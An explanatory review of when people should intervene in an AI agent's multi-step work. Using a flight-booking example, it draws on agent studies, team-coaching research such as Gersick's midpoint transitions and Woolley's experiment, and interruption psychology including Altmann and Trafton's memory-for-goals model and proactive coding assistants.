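# When people should step in: the timing of human intervention in human-AI teams, and agents that adapt instead

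## What is a human intervention, and what would it mean to do without one?

An AI agent is a program, now usually a large language model with access to tools, that carries out a task in many steps, such as opening web pages, filling in forms and running code. Users can usually stop the agent, correct it or take over the work, which researchers call human intervention. They study its timing because a correction that rescues the task at one moment can come too late at another, or can disrupt an agent that was working well. Other researchers would rather make correction unnecessary by building agents that adjust to what their human partner does during the task.

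In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) gave twenty people a set of web tasks to do with an agent, including finding a round trip from Phoenix to Miami for at most $2,000. Suppose a user who now lives in Phoenix asks only for a cheap round trip to Miami. The agent finds an old address in the user's airline account and enters Philadelphia as the departure city. When the user sees this, they can stop the agent at once, or wait, since it may still catch the mistake itself. They can also say nothing and start on another part of the trip, such as looking up long-stay parking at the Phoenix airport, and leave the agent to infer the mistake from that.

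### The terms

The user and the agent form a human-AI team, which means at least one person and one AI agent who share a goal and depend on each other's actions to reach it. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a review of 133 studies, uses much the same definition and excludes studies in which people merely use an AI-supported tool. The booking agent is a teammate, unlike a spelling checker, because it depends on the user to know which city is right and the user depends on it to do the searching.

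In a human intervention, a person deliberately stops, corrects, redirects or takes over an agent's work while it is under way. Instructions given beforehand and complaints made afterwards do not count.

Interruption is the wider term, meaning any event that suspends a person's or an agent's current activity before they finish it. A phone call can be an interruption, and so can a question from an agent while the user is doing other work. An intervention is often an interruption, but not always, because some agents can read a user's note between two steps and carry on. Psychologists tend to use the word "interruption" more narrowly. In *Opportune moments for task interruptions*, Hirsch, Moretti and colleagues (2025) use it for cases where a person has to suspend a primary task to do a secondary one. *Examining the cognitive processes underlying resumption costs in task-interruption contexts*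 distinguishes this from distraction, such as a loud conversation nearby, which a person only has to ignore.

Two more terms come from the same research. A breakpoint is a boundary between two subtasks, where a person has little to hold in mind. In the booking, there is one between choosing the flight and entering the passenger details. The resumption lag is the time between the end of an interruption and the first action back on the original task. If the agent asks about the departure city while the user is writing an email, the lag runs from the user's answer to the next keystroke in the email.

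### Four things that one word runs together

Either the user or the agent can start an intervention. The user can interrupt after noticing a mistake, or the agent can stop and ask for a missing detail, such as which city the user is leaving from. To ask, the agent has to recognise that it is guessing, and some agents do this better than others. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave three models tasks with a piece of information missing and a tool for asking about it. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 of its 100 sessions, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

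The developer decides whether the user can intervene. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* sorts agents by the role they leave to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The agent contacts an approver only when it hits an obstacle, such as a missing password, or needs approval for a consequential step. An observer can only read the activity log and use an emergency off-switch. The essay treats the user's role as a design decision separate from the agent's capability, so a developer could offer the same booking agent at any of the five levels.

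An intervention can also give the agent information ("I'm leaving from Phoenix"), after which it redoes the search, or transfer control, as when the user takes the mouse and changes the field. In the essay's scheme, a collaborator can do both, while a consultant can pause the agent and send it messages but may be unable to take over. Studies often cover only one of the two. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) interrupt web agents with messages that add, revise or retract a requirement, and leave the agent's progress as it was. Guo and colleagues define an intervention as an unbroken stretch of steps in which the person is in control. A user who typed a correction but never touched the page would count as interrupting the agent in the first study but not as intervening in the second, so their results are not directly comparable.

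Researchers usually measure the timing of an intervention by its position, which is how far through the task it comes as a share of the total steps. A user who steps in at step 3 of 10 does so at 30%. But nobody knows the total while the agent is still working. Zou and colleagues solve this by running each task once without interruption and placing the message, by default, 60% of the way through that run. Gulati and colleagues use the average length of runs in which the agent had complete instructions as the total. Guo and colleagues average the positions of every step the person takes, which mixes timing with duration. Under their method, a user who steps in at step 3 of 10 and keeps control through step 10 gets a position of 65%.

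The last element is handback, the return of control to the agent after an intervention. After changing the city to Phoenix, the user can let the agent resume or book the flight themselves. Guo and colleagues compute a handback rate, the share of a user's interventions after which the agent takes at least one more action, and it varies a good deal between people. One group in their data stepped in seldom and late and then tended to finish the job themselves, so for them an intervention was closer to giving up on the agent. Another group stepped in earlier and briefly, and consistently gave control back. A message that carries only information involves no handback, because the agent keeps control throughout.

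### Why the moment matters

Early correction prevents wasted work. The agent will have to redo every fare comparison it makes from Philadelphia, and once it has bought a non-refundable ticket, correcting it does very little good.

Gulati and colleagues measured how quickly a clarification loses its value during a run. They gave agents incomplete instructions and supplied the missing piece after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the expected run. On a benchmark of short tool-using tasks, agents that lacked the goal (what exactly they were to produce) succeeded at least once in three attempts in 78% of cases when the clarification came at the 10% mark, 50% when it came at the 30% mark, and 40% when it never came. By 70% of the run, telling the agent its goal no longer helped. Information about which data to use remained helpful until roughly halfway. The researchers attribute the decline to commitment,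 meaning that the more of an agent's past actions depend on the missing fact, the less a correction can recover. A departure city is probably more like a goal in this respect, since the whole search depends on it. The samples are small, between 5 and 28 combinations of task and model for each kind of information, and this benchmark showed the strongest effect of the three they used.

Late correction, however, rests on more evidence. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) followed five models through long research questions and tested whether signs of uncertainty, such as the agent's stated confidence, could distinguish runs that would fail from runs that would succeed. They scored each sign by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen failure as more doubtful than a randomly chosen success; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. No sign scored above 0.60 halfway through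 the run, and all were still below 0.70 at 90%. Stated confidence reached 0.85 only with the final answer.

The reason appears to be that agents switch from one line of search to another during a run. On one of the benchmarks, 87% of runs contained at least one such switch, and the average was 8.5 per run. Doubt at step 10 may therefore concern a path that the agent has left by step 15.

Intervening on little evidence can do harm as well as waste effort. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) traces nearly all the damage from interventions to the first steps of runs in which the agent would otherwise have succeeded immediately. A single rollback at that point often made the agent abandon a correct answer and search for another.

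It is unclear how much this should worry the user in the booking case, because Li and colleagues tested signals that software can read off a model, and a person looking at the screen has other sources of information. The user knows their home city, so they can already tell that Philadelphia is wrong and gain little by waiting. Waiting makes more sense when the user cannot tell whether the agent has made a mistake. If the agent starts pricing flights to Fort Lauderdale, it may have misread the destination or found a cheaper airport close to Miami, and a few more steps will show which. Some researchers have tried to turn this trade-off into a rule for calculating the best moment to intervene.

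### Leaving the agent to work it out

The alternative to human intervention is adaptation, in which the agent changes its behaviour based on what it observes of its partner and the task while the work continues. In the booking case, the agent would notice the search for parking in Phoenix, change the departure city and search for fares again, without the user having to say anything.

Team psychology distinguishes explicit coordination, which uses messages, instructions or agreed plans, from implicit coordination, which works without messages. Konradt, Schippers and colleagues (2021), in *Teams in Transition*, take this distinction from earlier work on human teams, in which members coordinate implicitly when they "anticipate the actions and needs of their colleagues" and adjust their own behaviour to suit. A typed correction is explicit coordination, while an adaptive agent attempts the implicit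 kind. *Improving Teamwork Competencies in Human-Machine Teams* identifies implicit coordination as the primary gap in how machines coordinate with people.

An agent that adapts spares the user an interruption, but it has to decide when to adapt. Someone who looks up parking in Phoenix may live there or may be picking up a friend. If the agent switches the departure city to Phoenix on that evidence alone, it will sometimes be wrong, but if it waits for clearer evidence, it will keep pricing flights from Philadelphia in the meantime. The agent also can't infer anything from activity it can't see, such as a parking search on the user's phone.

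In practice, designers mix the two. Guo and colleagues built a web agent that uses records of past sessions to learn when people with a given working style tend to step in. It then asks its user for help only at steps where it predicts they would do so. The agent adapts the timing of its requests to the user, but the user still makes the correction. Research on automation has a similar debate about who should decide how much of a job the machine does. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) distinguishes adaptive automation, where the system decides, from adaptable automation, where the person does. People can prepare for a change they make themselves, but they are sometimes too busy to make it. The report cites a 2005 suggestion that a mix of both may be warranted.

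### From control rooms to agents that work alone

Human intervention in automated systems predates language models. In the late 1970s, an experimental control system for undersea robot arms let its operator interrupt a running program by pressing a stop button or by pulling on the control stick to take over. Engineers called this supervisory control. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, define it as the human activity of initiating, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically, as in power plants and modern aircraft. They describe it as a third wave in the study of people and machines. After the Second World War, researchers concentrated on displays and controls, and later on the whole loop of interaction between operator and machine. In the third wave, a computer closes the loop and a person "nominally directs and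 oversees" it, adjusting it from time to time. Sheridan and Hennessy admitted that the field knew little about what strategies such a person uses or how errors arise between the person and the computer.

By the late 1990s the argument had reached office software. One camp wanted better tools for users to manipulate things directly, and another wanted agents that would do the work for them. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz proposed combining the two and demonstrated the idea with LookOut, a system for scheduling meetings. *Uncertainty, Action, and Interaction*, also from 1999, makes the same case for "mixed-initiative" systems, which interweave direct control with automation.

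With current agents, more time passes between a person's instructions and the result. Guo and colleagues' standard tasks took an average of 8.7 steps, 1.6 of them by the person, and just under two minutes, which is short enough for a user to watch in full. Zou and colleagues describe agents that work for hours and act on their environment hundreds of times, and few people will watch such a run from beginning to end. By the time the user checks, the agent may have spent an hour searching from Philadelphia.

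## What does research on human teams say about when to step in?

Long before people worked with AI agents, psychologists studied how to step into the work of committees, student project groups and military crews. The person who stepped in was usually a manager or coach from outside the group. Most of this research is about when a group will act on outside advice. A smaller part, much of it military, is about how teams coordinate when they have little time to talk.

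### Eight groups and their deadlines

In *Time and Transition in Work Teams*, Gersick (1988) followed eight groups from their first meeting to their last. They included students analysing a business case, bank executives designing a new account and a university committee planning a computing institute. The projects took between a week and six months. The groups did not develop through the fixed stages that management textbooks then taught (forming, storming, norming and performing, as Tuckman named them in 1965). One team of students agreed on a plan within a minute of sitting down, while other groups argued for half the project.

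The groups all changed their approach halfway through the time they had been given. Each settled into a way of working at its first meeting, kept to it until the midpoint, then dropped it in a burst of activity. The new approach lasted until the project ended. Gersick called this pattern punctuated equilibrium, a term from natural history for long stable periods broken by short bursts of change.

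For example, the hospital administrators, five department heads, had twelve weeks to plan a one-day retreat for managers. At their first meeting they decided that the retreat should deal with trust, especially in their division chief, and that they would run it without an outside facilitator. Their leader was unwilling to ask the chief what he wanted. They spent the next six weeks proposing and rejecting ideas. At the fifth meeting, in week six, one member described a training simulation about the problems of middle managers, run by a nearby consultant. The group immediately adopted it, agreed to hire the consultant and prepared to show the plan to the chief.

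The idea of building the day around middle managers had already come up at the first meeting, and the group had discussed it with some enthusiasm at the fourth, but nobody could see a use for it while they were trying to make the trust theme work. An outsider who suggested it in week two would probably have failed to persuade the group.

The table shows when each group changed course and what happened at that meeting.

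| Group | Time allowed | Turning point | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students A | 11 days | Day 6 | Revised the first draft and planned a new one |
| Students B | 15 days | Day 7 | Stopped arguing about the task and outlined the analysis |
| Students C | 7 days | Day 4 | Agreed on goals and a full outline |
| Fundraising committee | 3 months | Third of four meetings | Revised its plan for evaluating agencies |
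| Bank task force | 34 days | Day 17 | Designed the whole account |
| Hospital administrators | 12 weeks | Week 6 | Chose a programme |
| Psychiatrists and social workers | 17 weeks | Week 9 | Leader picked a plan and dissolved the group |
| University committee | 14 weeks | Week 7 | Redefined its task and committed to it |

The midpoint here is a calendar date and has little to do with how much work a group has done. At that point, one student team had a complete outline and the hospital administrators had almost nothing. The bank executives changed course at the third of their four meetings, which would be an intervention position of 75% if each meeting counted as a step. The university committee was supposed to take 14 weeks but took six months. It changed course in week 7, halfway to the official deadline but only about a quarter of the way through the time it used.

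Gersick attributes the turning point to members pacing themselves against the deadline. Halfway through, they have as much time left as they have used, which makes it easy to compare their progress with where they ought to be. In seven of the eight groups, the turning-point meeting was the only one at which members worried aloud about finishing on time. ("The problem is, we're very short on time," said a student on day 6 of 11.) This worry then leads them to look for new ideas, often from outside the group.

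If this is right, an outsider has two good chances to change a group's direction. The first is the opening meeting, before the group settles into its habits. The second is the midpoint, when members know enough about the work to understand what an outsider tells them, feel that they must make progress, and still have time to change the design. Gersick advises managers to help a group get further with its existing approach between these two points, since attempts to replace it are likely to meet resistance. After the midpoint, the most useful help is practical, such as making sure the group has the resources to carry out its plan.

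There is less evidence for these two chances than for the pattern itself. Gersick analyzed all eight groups alone and presented the model as provisional. She did not interview the groups' supervisors or observe them outside the meetings, so she saw little of what happened when a supervisor pushed for a change at the wrong time. She also limited the model to groups with a deadline and some freedom to change how they work.

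According to *Time and Transition in Work Teams*, Psych Safety's annotated summary of Gersick's study, Seers and Woodruff reported in 1997 that the midpoint shift reflects people pacing a task under a deadline rather than how groups develop. This is a serious objection to Gersick's theory of groups, but it matters less to a manager, who can use the shift whatever its cause. It also implies that a team without a deadline may have no midpoint shift.

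Okhuysen and Waller (2002), in *Focusing on midpoint transitions*, used data from 80 experimental groups to examine the conditions under which the midpoint shift appears. They treat pacing by the clock as a "semistructure", a light structure that gets members to interrupt their work, evaluate it and consider other strategies. On this view, the midpoint is useful because it makes people stop and think, and a different prompt might do the same at another time.

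### The right help at the right time

Gersick only observed her groups, so her study could not show whether help at the midpoint improves results. In 1998, Woolley tested this by giving 30 three-person teams an identical task and varying both the content and the timing of an intervention. Some teams got help with how members related to each other. Others got help with the task itself, discussing what they needed, what resources they had, what stood in their way and how to finish. The help came either at the start or at the midpoint.

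Larsen reports in *The Second Half*, a summary of the experiment for managers, that teams that received task help at the midpoint did about twice as well as the others. Task help at the start had no comparable effect, and neither did interpersonal help at either time. Task help probably worked better at the midpoint because people need some experience of a task before they can say anything useful about how to do it. The discussions worked best in teams that no single member dominated.

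Woolley also asked the teams to rate their own productivity. The least productive teams rated themselves about as highly as the most productive teams, which had done twice as much. A supervisor who waits for a struggling team to ask for help may therefore not hear from it before the deadline.

A doubling is a very large effect, and the experiment was small. Its thirty teams were split among four combinations of content and timing, with seven or eight teams in each, so a few unusually good teams could have changed the result a lot. The comparison of timings is still more informative than anything in Gersick's study, because Woolley chose when each team got help.

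In *A Theory of Team Coaching*, Hackman and Wageman (2005) turned such findings into a general scheme that matches each function of coaching to a time. Coaching that builds motivation belongs at the start, when members are deciding how much effort to put in. Advice on strategy belongs at the midpoint, when they have some experience to draw on. Coaching that helps members learn from the work belongs at the end, when they have time to reflect. They also set out conditions under which coaching is unlikely to help. For example, a team whose procedures are fixed in advance can't do much with advice on strategy.

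The middle part of this scheme has the best support, since Woolley tested it directly. Gersick's observations agree with it, but they are not an independent test because Hackman and Wageman drew on them to build the theory. Her observations of first meetings show that a group's early approach tends to last, which is a reason to get it right, but they provide little evidence on whether motivational coaching at that point produces more effort later. *Conceptualizing the Distinctiveness of Team Coaching*, a review of the field, concludes that an empirically validated theory of team coaching does not yet exist.

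The value of a strategy discussion also depends on the task. Hackman, Weiss and Brousseau (1974), in *Effects of Task Performance Strategies on Group Performance Effectiveness*, had small groups assemble electrical components. In some groups every member had all the relevant information, and in others each had a different part of it. Getting members to discuss their strategy helped the groups with divided information but not the others. Information is usually divided between a person and an AI agent too. In the booking example, the user knows the home city and the agent knows the fares.

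Woolley also found that interpersonal help achieved little, which the laboratory setting may partly explain. *Teams and Tasks* (2003) argues that such help does little when short-lived teams work on short, artificial tasks, as is common in research, and does more for ongoing teams and for teams with longer, real projects. People who have just met and will never work together again have little reason to repair their relationship.

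### Pauses inside the work

Most projects give teams more than one chance to rethink. Marks, Mathieu and Zaccaro argued in 2001 that teams alternate between planning and acting, often many times in one project. During the planning periods, which they call transition phases, a team is mainly evaluating its work or planning how to reach a goal, according to the definition UC San Diego quotes. UC San Diego's *Action Phase Processes* quotes a definition of action phases as "periods of time when teams conduct activities leading directly to goal accomplishment".

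For the trip to Miami, setting the budget and dates is planning, and searching for fares is action. If no flight costs less than $2,000, the user and the agent have to go back to planning. That is a good time for advice that changes the plan, because the team is already comparing options and has less half-finished work to abandon. During an action phase, team members mostly need to track progress, cover for each other and do the steps in the right order. Help with those things can't wait for the next planning session.

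This classifies what teams do, but it doesn't by itself show that advice works better in one phase than the other. Okhuysen and Eisenhardt's *Integrating Knowledge in Groups* (2002) came closer to a test. Members of each group had to combine what they knew. Some groups received a simple instruction to share information, some to question one another and some to manage their time, while a control group received none. The groups told to question one another or manage their time combined their knowledge better than the groups told to share it.

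Okhuysen and Eisenhardt attribute this to the pauses that the instructions prompted. Stopping to check the time or ask a question opened a "window of opportunity" in which members noticed and fixed problems with how they were working, going well beyond what they had been told to do. The most effective groups made these changes in a few concentrated bursts and worked on the task in between. So an intervention can help a human team even if its content is trivial, provided that it makes people pause and consider how they are working.

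Managers still have to choose between instructing a group beforehand and waiting to see whether it goes wrong. Fisher's *An ounce of prevention or a pound of cure* (2016), whose title refers to this choice, reports two experiments on groups making decisions. The studies above give arguments for both options. An early instruction can prevent a bad habit from forming, but the group may not yet see why it matters. A later one can refer to something that has just happened in the discussion, but members may already have committed to an answer.

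An intervention's effect can also change over time, so measuring it once may miss part of it. *Effects and timing of developmental peer appraisals in self-managing work groups* followed 511 students in 80 groups whose members gave each other structured feedback face to face. Their ratings of motivation, cohesion and open communication improved immediately. How long the improvement lasted depended on how close the feedback came to the deadline. These ratings were the students' own perceptions, and Woolley's teams judged their own performance poorly.

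### Telling people things before they ask

Every intervention so far involves somebody talking to the team, and sending and reading messages takes time and attention away from the task. MacMillan and colleagues called this communication overhead in a 2004 chapter on team cognition. The loss may be trivial in an office, but a ship's crew tracking several aircraft has little time for questions.

In *Adaptive Team Coordination* (1999), Entin and Serfaty proposed that good teams under stress rely less on explicit coordination and more on what members already know about the situation and each other's jobs. They trained military teams to make this shift, and those teams improved on their earlier performance and did better than a control group.

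Researchers in this tradition measure the shift with an anticipation ratio, the number of messages that pass on information divided by the number that request it. A high ratio suggests that members know what their colleagues need and send it before being asked. This is only partly implicit coordination, because members still send messages, but it saves their colleagues from having to ask and wait for an answer.

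*Measuring Implicit Spatial Coordination in Teams* (Nguyen, Woolley and Gonzalez, 2025) summarises Rico and colleagues' account of what makes implicit coordination possible. In that account, people need a shared understanding of the current situation both to anticipate their colleagues' needs and to adjust to them. For example, a nurse may anticipate which instrument a surgeon needs and hand it over before being asked. If the surgeon then changes the procedure, the nurse has to notice and reach for something else.

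Nguyen and colleagues tried to measure this in teams that could not talk. They put 136 people into teams of two medics and two engineers, 34 teams in all, and gave each team five minutes to rescue victims on an online map. Players could see only five squares around themselves, along with icons showing each teammate's role and position. Some victims lay under rubble that an engineer had to clear before a medic could help. The most seriously injured could be rescued only in the first three minutes, and only with a medic and an engineer next to them at the same time.

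The measure most clearly linked to a team's score was how well the two roles divided up the map:

*specialisation = E × (1 − O)*

O is the overlap, the number of squares that both roles visited divided by the number that either visited. E compares how widely each role ranged, using the entropy of its movements, which is higher when visits are spread evenly over many squares. The researchers divide the difference between the two entropies by the larger one and subtract the result from 1. If the medics have an entropy of 4 and the engineers 5, E is 0.8. If both roles visited a quarter of the visited squares, O is 0.25 and the team scores 0.8 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.6.

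Teams that scored higher on specialisation rescued more. There was also marginal evidence that teams did best when medics and engineers moderately adjusted the distance between them as the task changed, so people who constantly reposition themselves may do no better than people who hardly adjust at all. The study is correlational, so dividing up the map may partly be a sign of a good team instead of a cause of its success. Still, it suggests that a silent team needs a sensible division of labour as well as quick reactions.

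### What carries over to a team with an AI member

None of these teams included an AI agent, and their projects mostly lasted much longer than a flight booking. The person who stepped in was also usually an outsider, whereas the user of an agent is a member of the team and often has the missing information. Still, some findings depend on features of the work that don't change when one member is a machine, while others depend on how people feel.

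Woolley's teams did best when the intervention came at the midpoint, and this is the clearest case of a finding that should not be applied to agents. The midpoint matters to people because they notice that half their time has gone and worry about the rest, and an agent has no obvious reason to do the same. The results of Gulati and colleagues, described in the previous section, also favor stepping in much earlier. Supplying a missing goal had lost most of its value to the agent by the 30% mark, so a user who waited until halfway would have missed most of the benefit.

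Gersick's finding about first meetings applies better to agents. Her groups built on assumptions they made in the first few minutes and then had trouble considering alternatives. An agent that starts from the wrong city also builds on its assumption, because each search depends on the last. The causes differ, since the administrators could not see the use of a better idea and the agent lacks a fact. But both cases give the user a reason to check the basic assumptions before the work begins. Checking early need not conflict with the evidence that very early interventions can derail agents that would have succeeded. That evidence concerns rollbacks triggered by a prediction of failure, whereas a user can supply a home city without making such a prediction.

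Hackman and Wageman's advice on motivation depends on human traits. A pep talk at the start of a project is meant to make people care about it and try harder, and there is little reason to expect an agent to need one for that. The user's motivation still matters, because a bored user may stop watching. People remember at least some of what they learn from coaching at the end of a project, but an agent will carry the lesson into its next task only if its developer has given it a way to store and use it.

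Neither Woolley's teams nor current agents can be relied on to report that they are doing badly, so someone else has to decide when to check on them. Her worst teams thought they were doing fine, and Li and colleagues found that an agent's stated confidence was a poor predictor of failure until the agent gave its final answer.

The distinction between planning and acting probably applies best to human-AI teams, because it describes the structure of the task. Changing the travel dates wastes less work before the search for fares than after it, whether a person or an agent does the searching. But an agent may finish planning in a few seconds without showing the user any of it, so a developer who wants users to step in at that point has to make the agent stop and display its plan. It is less certain that a pause alone would help an agent the way it helped Okhuysen and Eisenhardt's groups. People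 who stopped to check the time also noticed other problems, but an agent told to check the time may do only that and continue.

The anticipation ratio would be easy to compute from a log of messages between a user and an agent, without any assumptions about feelings. An agent that reports a sudden rise in fares before the user asks is doing what Entin and Serfaty wanted from their teams. But a high ratio is not always good, because an agent could achieve one by sending too many reports, and each report may interrupt the user.

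Researchers who plan human-agent teams for emergencies and military operations have begun to build on this kind of work. In *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making*, Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn (2026) propose that a team's plan should set out when people can intervene, particularly before decisions that are ethically sensitive or have large consequences. They argue that human control depends on when a decision comes and how long the person has to think about it, as well as on who has the authority to make it.

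They also recommend briefings before the work, short meetings during it and debriefings afterwards, so that the team can regularly check its progress and replan. For moments with no time to meet, they suggest rehearsed "plays", borrowed from sports playbooks, in which each member already knows what to do. A rescue team might have one for losing contact with a drone, so that its members don't have to negotiate who searches where. Work agreements can specify in advance how much the agent may do alone and what it must report, and the team can change these terms as conditions change.

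Neerincx and colleagues cite research showing that time pressure narrows attention, encourages people to settle on an answer too early and strengthens their commitment to initial choices. Gersick's groups, by contrast, became more open to new ideas when they noticed the deadline. The two findings can both be right, because her groups still had half their time left at that point, while an operator in an emergency may have seconds. A planned opportunity to intervene is therefore much more useful if it comes while the person can still consider alternatives.

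The guidelines come from a reading of the literature and two expert workshops, one of which had 21 participants. Neerincx and colleagues did not compare teams that followed them with teams that didn't. They also recommend changing the division of work between people and agents according to urgency and workload, which could be hard to combine with intervention points fixed in advance. For the flight booking, a reasonable compromise would be for the agent to search without interruption but always stop before payment and show the city, dates and price, with no countdown.

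## What does it cost a person to be interrupted, and when does it cost least?

People who hand a flight booking to an agent usually do something else while it works, such as writing an email. If the agent asks which city they are leaving from, they have to stop to answer. If it never asks, they may stop anyway to check its progress. *Oasis* (Iqbal and Bailey, 2010), a paper on software that schedules notifications, cites evidence that notifications disrupt people's work, but so does repeatedly checking for new information. Users would rather put up with notifications than turn them off and check for themselves. An agent that keeps quiet therefore doesn't necessarily save its user any interruptions. Its developer can still influence when they come and how easily the user recovers.

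### How people lose their place

Psychologists often explain why interruptions are disruptive with a theory from Altmann and Trafton's *Memory for goals* (2002), which proposes that goals fade like any other memory. A goal is a mental record of something a person intends to do, such as finish the sentence they are typing. Earlier theories treated goals like a stack of papers, with older goals intact beneath newer ones. *Interrupting Problem Solving* explains that if those theories were right, people could resume a suspended goal instantly and without error.

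In their model, every goal has a level of activation, and the most active goal directs what the person does next. Activation depends on how often the person has called the goal to mind and how old the goal is:

*m = ln(n / √T)*

Here *m* is the activation, *n* is the number of times the person has retrieved the goal, and *T* is the goal's age in seconds. Suppose the user concentrates on the next sentence of the email for two seconds. The model allows one retrieval every tenth of a second, so *n* is 20, and when the goal is four seconds old its activation is ln(20/2), or 2.3. If the agent's question then makes the user stop thinking about the sentence, the activation falls to ln(20/10), or 0.7, by the time the goal is 100 seconds old. After the same two seconds of concentration, a four-second-old goal of answering the agent has an activation of 2.3, well above 0.7, so the user retrieves that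 goal instead.

Concentrating harder on the sentence would protect it, but a very strong goal keeps intruding after the person has finished with it. Altmann and Trafton's model predicted that the best compromise was one to two seconds of concentration per goal in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs in which players form a new goal about every seven seconds. The prediction was roughly right, since players spent 2.4 seconds per goal when planning, including the time to work out the next goal.

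A goal that has become less active in memory than competing goals needs a cue to bring it back. For the email, this could be the half-written sentence on the screen. The cue works only if the person had it in mind together with the goal before the interruption and sees it again afterwards. This makes the few seconds between a phone ringing and someone answering it valuable, because the person can use them to note where they are. Altmann and Trafton call this period the interruption lag. The resumption lag is the time between the end of the interruption and the return to the task, and a longer one means that the person is having more trouble retrieving the goal.

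Altmann and Trafton tested their model on the puzzle and offered these points about interruptions as predictions. Hodgetts and Jones (2003) tested the predictions with a similar puzzle, the Tower of London, and found that people resumed significantly faster if they had a short time to prepare before the interruption. In Hodgetts and Jones (2006), people took longer to retrieve a goal after a longer interruption, as expected if goals fade. They also took longer after a more complex interruption. Fading alone does not explain the effect of complexity, and Hodgetts and Jones suggest that limits on mental processing may matter as much as time. *A memory for goals model of prospective memory* (Trafton and Harrison, 2023) extends the theory to how people remember to do something later.

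### Better and worse moments

If suspended goals fade, the best time to interrupt people is when they have no unfinished goal to remember. This is roughly the case at a breakpoint, where one step of a task ends and the next begins. In *If Not Now, When?*, Adamczyk and Bailey (2004) first had 25 people watch recordings of computer tasks and mark the breakpoints. They then interrupted 16 others during three kinds of task: correcting a document, summarising a video clip and finding a publication on the web. Each interruption filled the screen with the opening of a news story and asked for a headline. It came at a breakpoint that most viewers had agreed on, in the middle of a step, or at a random time.

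People rated their annoyance 56% higher, their frustration 49% higher and their time pressure 55% higher when the interruption came mid-step than when it came at a breakpoint. They also judged the software more respectful of their work when it waited for a breakpoint.

The experiment gives less support for the idea that good timing saves time. Adamczyk and Bailey found that the timing of interruptions had no significant effect on how long the tasks took or on the resumption lag, though their log recorded events only to the nearest second and could have missed a small difference. Interrupting at breakpoints was also better than interrupting at random moments by a statistically significant margin only for time pressure. Avoiding the worst moments may therefore matter more than finding the best one. In the video task, the mid-step interruption covered the clip people were trying to watch, which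 would annoy anyone regardless of how much they had to remember.

Other experiments did find effects on speed and errors. Bailey and Konstan (2006) interrupted people either between tasks or during them, across six kinds of task, including adding, counting and reading comprehension. According to Iqbal and Bailey's summary, interruptions during a task made people take up to 27% longer, make up to twice as many errors and feel up to twice as anxious.

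Breakpoints also differ in size. Iqbal and Bailey distinguish three sizes, with examples from programming. A programmer passes a fine breakpoint when they stop editing code and run it, a medium one when they move to another file in the same project, and a coarse one when they leave the project to put on music. In *Leveraging Characteristics of Task Structure to Predict the Cost of Interruption* (2006), Iqbal and Bailey measured the resumption lag after interruptions at different breakpoints. The coarser the breakpoint, the shorter the lag.

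The cost of an interruption also depends on how far someone has got with a task. Cutrell, Czerwinski and Horvitz studied people who received instant messages while working at a computer. People were more likely to forget what they were looking for when a message came early in a search than when it came late. This fits the memory model if people keep reminding themselves of their target as they search, because they have done so only a few times when an early message arrives.

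Outside the laboratory, the delays can be much longer. Iqbal and Bailey cite studies in which people took 10 to 25 minutes to resume what they were doing after an interruption. Fading memory alone probably doesn't explain such long delays, and people may have spent some of that time on other things.

### When the interrupter is an AI assistant

The news stories in these experiments were unrelated to people's work. An AI assistant usually interrupts with something relevant, which may make up for some of the disruption.

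In *Assistance or Disruption?*, Pu, Xia and colleagues (2025) compared three versions of a coding assistant built on GPT-4, a language model from 2023. Eighteen computer science students each wrote three small Python programs, such as an event scheduler, one with each version. The basic version responded only to the student's requests. A proactive version also stepped in unprompted, by sending messages or editing the code. The full version was just as proactive but more visible, with its own cursor, a note about what it was doing and conversations attached to particular lines of code.

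| Version of the assistant | Average time to take in a response | Disruption (1–7) | Student's awareness of the AI's actions (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 34.5 seconds | 1.56 | 6.56 |
| Proactive | 19.8 seconds | 4.61 | 4.17 |
| Proactive and visible | 18.7 seconds | 3.78 | 5.44 |

Students took in the proactive assistants' responses much faster, perhaps because the help arrived when it was relevant. Some of the difference may also be because the messages were easier to read, since many merely acknowledged a finished piece of code and offered more help. But the average task took just under 17 minutes, with no significant difference between versions.

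Students rated both proactive versions significantly more disruptive than the basic one. They said the visible cursor helped them follow what the AI was doing, and they rated the proactive version with the cursor less disruptive than the one without it, but that difference was small enough to be chance.

The most useful results for timing come from the log of 398 times the assistant stepped in unprompted. Students used the help in 53% of cases and ignored or missed it in 35%. In the other 12%, it disrupted their work without helping them. They responded best just after pasting in several lines of code (73%), writing a comment (69%) or running the program (67%). Comments also led to many unwanted interruptions, because some students wrote them only as notes to themselves. Pasting code and running it are both breakpoints. Finishing a block of code is too, but students ignored about half of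 the messages they got then, and many of those messages contained nothing they needed.

The assistant also stepped in when a student had done nothing for 30 seconds, on the assumption that an idle person has attention to spare. Students said they were usually thinking hard at those moments. A current model would probably write better messages than GPT-4 did, but it would have the same trouble telling a thinking programmer from an idle one.

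Debugging made up 26% of all interactions with the assistant but only 7% of the disruptions. Students who had just watched their program fail were often waiting for an explanation. Interactions while students were writing new code were not especially disruptive. That stage had the most disruptions, as Pu and colleagues emphasise, but it accounted for 33% of disruptions and 38% of interactions.

### Advisers to whole teams

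An AI that advises a team can distract several people at once. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, funded six such advisers and tested them on a rescue mission in the video game Minecraft. A medic, an engineer and a transporter had to find victims in a collapsed building and carry them to the right treatment area. The adviser monitored their play and sent text messages to one or more of them.

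In *Artificial Social Intelligence in Action*, Williams, Bendell and colleagues (2023) sorted the messages by content and compared the mix each team received with its score. Teams scored higher when more of the messages they received passed on information, such as that a nearby victim was ready to move (a correlation of 0.32), or reported progress (0.25). They scored lower when more of the messages were motivational (−0.24). These correlations are modest, and the strongest accounts for about a tenth of the variation in scores.

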